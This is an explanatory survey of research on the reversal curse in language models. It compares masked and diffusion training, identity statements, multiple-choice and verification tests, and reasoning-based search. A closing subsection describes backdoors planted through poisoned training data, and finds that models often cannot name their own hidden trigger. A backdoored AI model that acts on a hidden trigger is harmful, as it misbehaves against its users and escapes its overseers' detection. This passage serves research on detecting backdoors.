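On a task of recalling invented keys and values, next-token training scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards, whether or not the training data included token-reversed text. Fixed-rate masking scored 21% and 22%, and varying-rate masking scored 100% in both directions. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, models trained with varying-rate masking gave the full name from a birth date alone 68% of the time. Golovneva and colleagues had scored close to zero on that question with every kind of reversed text they tried, although they used ten times as many people.

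But masked training is harder because the model has to make many more kinds of prediction. Reverse accuracy on the biographies kept rising long after forward accuracy reached 100%. The benefit was also much smaller on real Wikipedia text. A model with 100 million parameters answered 7.9% of reverse questions correctly after varying-rate masking, compared with 4.3% after next-token training, but it answered fewer forward questions correctly with masking (11%) than with next-token training (14%).

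Diffusion language models apply much the same objective on a large scale. They generate text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems without fine-tuning it on the task.

| Line asked for | LLaDA (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | GPT-4o |
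|---|---|---|---|
| Previous line | 42.4% | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| Next line | 48.8% | 75.9% | 82.7% |

*Large Language Diffusion Models* describes LLaDA's lead in recalling the previous line of a poem as large, but its lead over Qwen is only about 22 poems. LLaDA's scores in the two directions are much closer than GPT-4o's, mainly because LLaDA is 34 points worse at recalling the next line. The test shows that LLaDA lacks the usual large gap between directions, but it is weaker evidence that masked training improves a model's recall in reverse.

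LLaDA also trailed strong auto-regressive models of its time in general ability. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a better model of the same size, and notes that diffusion models can overtake auto-regressive ones when training has to repeat limited data. With plentiful data, diffusion models may need much more compute. Early comparisons found that masked diffusion needed up to 16 times as much as auto-regressive training to reach the same loss, but *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines that estimate.

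Pan and colleagues found a way to get much of the benefit without a diffusion model. They hid some of the words in a text, choosing different ones at each step, and trained an ordinary model to write out the full text with the partly hidden version in its prompt. For example, the prompt might contain "[blank] [blank] is the director of A Journey Through Time". The model still predicts from left to right, but when it writes "Daphne Barrington", the film's title is already in the prompt.

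The table below shows their results for models with 8 billion parameters. Each score is the share of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's answer, which is more lenient than an exact match. Only the second row used paraphrases.

| Model and fine-tuning | Name-first facts, forward | Name-first facts, reverse | Biographies, reverse | Wikipedia, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 37.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
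| Llama, same-order paraphrases | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama, reverse training | 63.7% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama, masked | 65.8% | 94.9% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA | 87.3% | 91.3% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

Masked training is probably the most practical of the remedies for adding new facts to an existing model. It needs no paraphrases, list of names or second model, though each example contains the text twice. Its success also suggests that diffusion models' advantage comes from their training task, not from the way they generate text. However, each dataset had at most a hundred documents, and the experiments did not test masked training as a way to pretrain an ordinary model. Reverse training did surprisingly poorly, given that Golovneva and colleagues had reached 89.7% with a similar method on the same kind of facts. The two groups used different models and tests, which may explain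 some of the gap.

Masked training alone is not enough, according to Jeon and colleagues, because the model also has to store the link from B to A in a form it can use in either order. In their one-layer masked model, a visible token B at position j adds

α(i, j) · Y(A, B)

to the score of A at hidden position i. Y(A, B) is the stored link from B to A, and it does not depend on position. The attention weight α(i, j) determines how much of that link the model uses, and it does depend on position. Training on the original order strengthens Y(A, B), which then helps with the reverse question as long as the model still pays attention to B when B comes first.

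Jeon and colleagues tested whether position encoding affects reversal by comparing masked models that differed only in how they encode position. They trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its uppercase partner, then had them predict the lowercase letter with the order swapped. A next-token model scored 0%. A masked model that added a learned position vector to each token scored 11.5%, because this makes the stored link between the letters depend on position. With RoPE, which rotates the vectors that determine attention and is the method LLaDA uses, the masked model scored 43.1%. With ALiBi, which only adjusts attention by distance, it scored 99.8%. All three masked models had the same training objective and learned the original order almost perfectly, so the objective alone cannot explain their scores on the swapped order.

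Diffusion models can therefore still fail, as *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper continued LLaDA's masked pretraining on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned the model to answer questions. The model scored 92.0% on "Who is A's parent?", 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on "Whose parent is B?". Some of this drop comes from wording, since the model scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which also asks for the parent. But wording cannot explain the results for companies and their chief executives, where LLaDA scored 83.7% on the trained question and 77.8% on a rewording in the same direction, but below 0.4% on both reverse questions.

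He and colleagues blame the one-sided data, the lack of text linking a relation to its inverse, and the hiding of names piece by piece. Hiding only part of a name can produce garbled answers such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". Their second training stage may also have contributed, because it hid only the answer, training only one direction for 50 passes. Their remedy, DiffER, hides whole names and adds reversed statements and exercises on inverse relations for a sample of the facts. It raised the 46.7% to 49.8% and the chief executive scores to just under 3%. The 200 facts it stated in both orders could account for gains this small.

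### Identity statements

Instead of training on reversed facts, Ma and colleagues added uninformative statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. They call this an identity bridge and proved that it is enough to overcome the reversal curse in a one-layer transformer.

The proof concerns N pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ), such as wives and husbands. The model attends equally to the entity and the relation in a question, and it scores answers using a matrix W, the product of two trained matrices. The reverse relation has the opposite vector to the forward relation, and the identity relation has the zero vector. Under these assumptions, gradient descent tends towards the W with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) that still answers every training question by a fixed margin. If that W is unique, then for the reverse question about bᵢ:

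- After training on forward facts alone, score(aᵢ) − score(a) = 0 for every other a.
- After training on forward facts and identity statements, score(aᵢ) − score(y) > 0 for every other entity y.

A single pair, Alice and Bob, illustrates the idea. Ignoring relations, let W be a matrix with one column for each input and one row for each answer, and let x be the untrained score for the answer Alice given the input Bob.

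| | Input Alice | Input Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Alice | 1 (identity) | x |
| Score of Bob | 1 (forward fact) | 1 (identity) |

The nuclear norm of this matrix is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is √5, or about 2.24, when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Minimizing the norm therefore fills in the missing link. Without the identity statements, the two diagonal entries can be zero and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when the link is left at zero. In the full model, filling in the link makes Alice a more likely answer than Bob for the "wife" vector.

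The assumption about opposite vectors does a lot of work here, because it builds in the knowledge that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". Real models were also less cooperative. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 random pairs of names, and the plain form, "The name of Alice is Alice", failed completely. What worked was a set of three items for each pair:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
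- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

A model trained on these items as well as the forward facts correctly completed "The wife of Bob is" about 50% of the time, compared with 0% after training on the forward facts alone. For Barrington, the second item would be something like "The director of the film that Daphne Barrington directed is Daphne Barrington".

Accuracy was near 100% when each name was a one-token number but only about 10% with three-token names, which suggests the method would do poorly on full names like Daphne Barrington. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. The errors arose partly because the second item has an easy shortcut, which is to copy the name already in the question. The model learned this shortcut first and would answer that the wife of Bob is Bob.

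Whether this counts as learning without reverse data depends on the definition of reverse data. No training item gives Bob's name and asks for Alice, so the model has to make that connection itself. But the second item asks for a wife, and the answer is Alice. If the model infers that "Alice's husband" is Bob, the item effectively trains the link from Bob to Alice. This fits the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that models learn the reverse only when training makes them predict the source. Predicting the source is not enough, though, since "The name of Alice is Alice" also requires it but does not teach the reverse. The successful version also needs someone to write "wife" as the inverse of "husband", so it is better described as training on an indirect form of the reverse fact than as learning "B is A" from "A is B" alone.

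## What models store and what they can retrieve

A model that scores zero on reverse questions may have no link from B to A, or it may have one that the question fails to activate. Only more training can add a missing link, but a better prompt or some reasoning before the answer might be enough to activate an existing one.

### Multiple-choice questions

A change in the test gave the first sign that models could do more than the 2023 results suggested. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open chat models on the invented celebrities, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The researchers scored open answers by how many words of the correct answer they contained. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

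| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward (name given) | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Reverse (description given) | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Forward (description given) | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | Reverse (name given) | 4.9% | 28.1% |

For name-first facts, the model hardly ever produced the name from the description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. The description-first results are stranger because the model usually produced the name when asked an open-ended question, but did little better than guessing when it had to choose the name from four options.

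To find out why, Lin and colleagues told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact they knew before choosing an answer. The models nearly always began with a name, even when the question gave a description. This works for name-first facts, because the model can take each name in the list, recall its description and compare it with the question. For description-first facts, starting with a name requires recall in the order the model was not trained on. Asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton did and chose him, although the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne, was also on the list.

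The models' tendency to start from names was hard to train away. Scores stayed near chance even after 20 passes through the description-first data instead of three. Adding practice questions about other invented people improved scores only on questions about those people.

A model that recalls facts only in the trained order, and always starts from the name, would produce all four multiple-choice scores in the table. It could score 78.3% without any link from description to name. This explanation is simpler than that of Lin and colleagues, who concluded that models do learn that A and B are the same and that the reversal curse is a weakness in backward recall.

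Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than guessing on the multiple-choice test by Lampinen and colleagues. They scored each name by its likelihood after the description, so the model had no chance to start from the names.

### Facts from Wikipedia

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case that models store the reverse fact but can't easily retrieve it. The researchers, from Google and the Technion, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the source because it comes first in the article, and Paterson is the target. Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers.

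The study rests on two definitions:

- A model has **encoded** a fact if it usually gives the right target after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It can do this either by completing the sentence or by answering a question about it, and thinking is switched off.
- A model **knows** a fact if it usually gives the right answer to all four of a set of questions without the passage. Two are forward questions and two are reverse questions.

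"Usually" means in more than half of the answers that the grader could mark as right or wrong.

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts but knew only 62% of them without thinking. It recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts when asked forwards and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking added about 12 points to the forward score and 19 to the reverse score, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

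Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models associate the two entities in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and there seems to be no comparable test of models released later in 2026.

The researchers found the same drop on reverse questions when they included all the facts, not just the encoded ones, and also when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. They needed to check all the facts because the encoding test and the forward questions have the same answer, so looking only at encoded facts could have caused the drop.

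The interpretation is less secure because the encoding test measures only forward storage, so a fact can count as encoded even when the reverse link does not exist. For example, the four-token toy model would pass the test after training on "a then b", although nothing in that model leads from b to a.

It is also unclear how many of these facts the models had seen in only one order. A score of 74% is far above GPT-3's zero on the invented celebrities, probably because the web states many Wikipedia facts in both orders. Some of the reverse questions also contained extra clues. For example, many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so a question about the 18th festival also had to name the film's director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could answer by going from the director to the film, without reversing anything.

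### Checking an answer forwards

The multiple-choice result is the strongest evidence for a two-way link, but it has the same weakness as the 2024 result. When A is among the options, a model can retrieve what it has stored about A and check whether that matches B. It only has to pick the option with the highest P(B | A), the probability that ordinary training raises.

Bayes' rule shows how this relates to the open question:

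P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

P(B) is the same for every candidate, so a model with mutually consistent probabilities would rank the candidates the same way in both directions, once the forward scores were adjusted for how common each candidate is. The reversal curse violates this rule, which is why a model can recognize an answer that it cannot produce.

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, measured the difference on real parents and children. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rarely named a true child when asked to complete "[parent]'s child is". Seo and Lim then gave the models a list of candidate children and scored each candidate in two ways. The forward score was the probability of the parent's name after "[child]'s parent is", and the reverse score was the probability of the child's name after "[parent]'s child is".

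Forward scoring picked a true child in 90.7% of 1,390 cases. The best reverse score that needed no tuning did so in 75.2%, even after a correction for names that are likely in any context. This comparison favored the forward direction because the researchers had used forward scores to select the facts and draw up the lists of names. But forward scoring still led by 87.9% to 74.6% on 512 new parents, with lists of 64 names chosen without using the models, even though the reverse score was now tuned.

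Reverse scoring failed to identify the singer Paulina Rubio as the daughter of the actress Susana Dosamantes. It chose the actor Diego Luna, whose name is more probable to begin with. Correcting for that difference went too far and selected Odiseo Bichir, whose name is less probable than Rubio's. Forward scoring avoids the problem because it compares the probability of the same name, Dosamantes, after each candidate.

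The reverse scores were still far better than chance, so these models have some information in the reverse direction. Part of it comes from shared surnames, but forward scores remained better than reverse scores when parent and child had different surnames.

The better direction also depended on who was famous. Seo and Lim collected another 1,024 facts in which the parent was well known and the child had no English Wikipedia article. For these facts, the sentence that started with the parent worked better. The two sets of people also differ in era and kinds of names, but the result fits Berglund and colleagues' guess that web pages seldom start with an obscure person and go on to a famous relative.

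So a model can recognize the answer to a reverse question without having a two-way link. GPT-5 may have such links for many facts, but multiple-choice tests can't show that it does. The most nearly decisive test is still the description-first condition from 2024, in which starting from the name does not help. Recognition almost disappeared in that condition, even in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, though the models tested are now old.

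Models may still fail to retrieve some facts they have stored. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to questions they had got wrong. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while random tokens lowered accuracy. Models also continued a correct start more confidently than an equally probable wrong one, but they rarely found the correct start on their own. However, these were ordinary trivia questions, and a first token reveals part of the answer, much as a list of options does.

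### Searching by thinking

If a model can check candidates in the forward direction, it could also generate the candidates itself. A LessWrong commenter tried this on GPT-4 in 2023 by prompting it to list famous people and their mothers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained a model to do this in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*.

The researchers first fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 120 invented celebrities, 60 of whom appeared only with the name before the description. They also trained it to output random names from the dataset with no description in the prompt, because a model that never produces a name cannot propose it. Another model then wrote a handful of example thoughts that proposed names and checked them, and the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on these. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers,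 on reverse questions about 30 of the 60 name-first celebrities, and tested Gemini on the other 30.

In the paper's successful example, the model has to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It first recalls Cassidy Hammond, the architect of a floating city, and rejects the name. It then tries Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and Maxwell Alderwood, a mystery writer. After more than twenty wrong names, it reaches Dominic Mullins, recalls his description, and identifies the match. It checks a few more names, including a free-diver who reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, before settling on Mullins. At every step, the model goes from name to description, which is the order in the training data.

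The model makes recall errors even in this successful case. It credits the same mystery series to two different people and the same archaeological discovery to two others. It also attributes someone else's restaurant chain to Kyle Northwood before correcting itself. Some of these errors may be imitation, because the example thoughts deliberately included mistakes followed by corrections.

Ordinary fine-tuning failed completely, even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. Accuracy improved clearly with thinking and further with more attempts, but it stayed low on a single attempt. The same model did much better with the whole dataset in its prompt.

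The search can fail because the right name never comes up or because the model misremembers a description. The first problem alone is serious, because the printed example covers 28 of the 120 names, and 28 names picked at random would include the right one only 23% of the time.

Thinking nearly closed the gap for GPT-5 on Wikipedia facts, probably mainly because real facts are connected to many others that narrow the search. Someone trying to remember which band Bobby Paterson formed can think about Friends Again, Glasgow or the 1980s, and each may lead to the band. But nothing about the Kraken suggests the name Dominic Mullins. GPT-5 also had a much smaller gap to close, since it already recalled 74% of the encoded facts in reverse without thinking.

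A second experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues supports this explanation. They used a hierarchy of invented categories in which the model could infer some reversed facts by combining other facts but could get others only by direct reversal. When the model could infer the answer from other facts, thinking did much better than training on model-written reversals. Thinking also worked on a separate set of categories not used in the reinforcement learning, while the added reversals gave no benefit there. On direct reversals, thinking still did much worse than putting the data in the model's prompt.

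Calderon and colleagues favor the explanation that thinking helps a model retrieve the stored fact itself. Their evidence is that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and at most 20% of those it had not encoded. They also found that models trained to think became more consistent in their correct answers, which random variation between attempts would not explain. But proposing answers and checking them would produce both results too. That method works only if the model has stored the fact in the forward direction, which the encoding test measures.

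### One entry or two

Models trained with masking learn to answer many reverse questions directly. Researchers can therefore examine a successful model to see whether it stores one fact that it uses in both directions or a separate fact for each direction.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this training on the invented celebrities. BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly. Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model given a partly hidden copy of each sentence before the full one, reached 45.0%. When the training never hid the source, accuracy fell to 0%.

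They then compared the models' internal activations at the point where the answer belongs. If a model stored a fact as a single entry, its activations for the forward and reverse questions should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. They measured closeness with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and averaged the results over 20 facts. With both kinds of masked training, the activations for the reverse question stayed far from those for the forward one. Some distance is expected, though, because the model is about to produce a name in one case and a description in the other.

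A regular rule might still connect two distant entries. In some models of word meaning, the vector from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the vector from "woman" to "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a similar regularity between facts and their reverses. They subtracted the reverse fact's activations from the forward fact's, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of difference.

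In the left-to-right models, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact. In the models that read both ways, it mostly confused reversals with jumps to other facts about the same source. Neither kind of model seemed to have a common step for reversing facts. The simplest explanation is that masked training adds a second entry for the reverse question, which the model looks up separately.

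Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier can miss more complicated rules. For example, the transposed "husband" code in the work on bilinear representations need not appear as a constant difference between vectors. The results therefore do not show that a model cannot store a fact in a unified form, but they do suggest that masked training can produce correct answers without the shared representation of each entity that Wang and Sun consider necessary for a real solution.

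*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that editing a fact in a diffusion model from one side may have no effect on questions asked from the other side, even though the model's design allows prediction in both directions. The paper's remedy is to make the edit from both sides.

### Reports about hidden triggers

The reversal curse also limits what models can report about their own training. Someone who tampers with the training data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The model learns to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger, so asking it what triggers the behaviour is a reverse question. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) found that, outside restricted cases, models could not reliably name their trigger even after training meant to teach them the reverse direction. A model's failure to report a trigger is therefore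 weak evidence that it has none.
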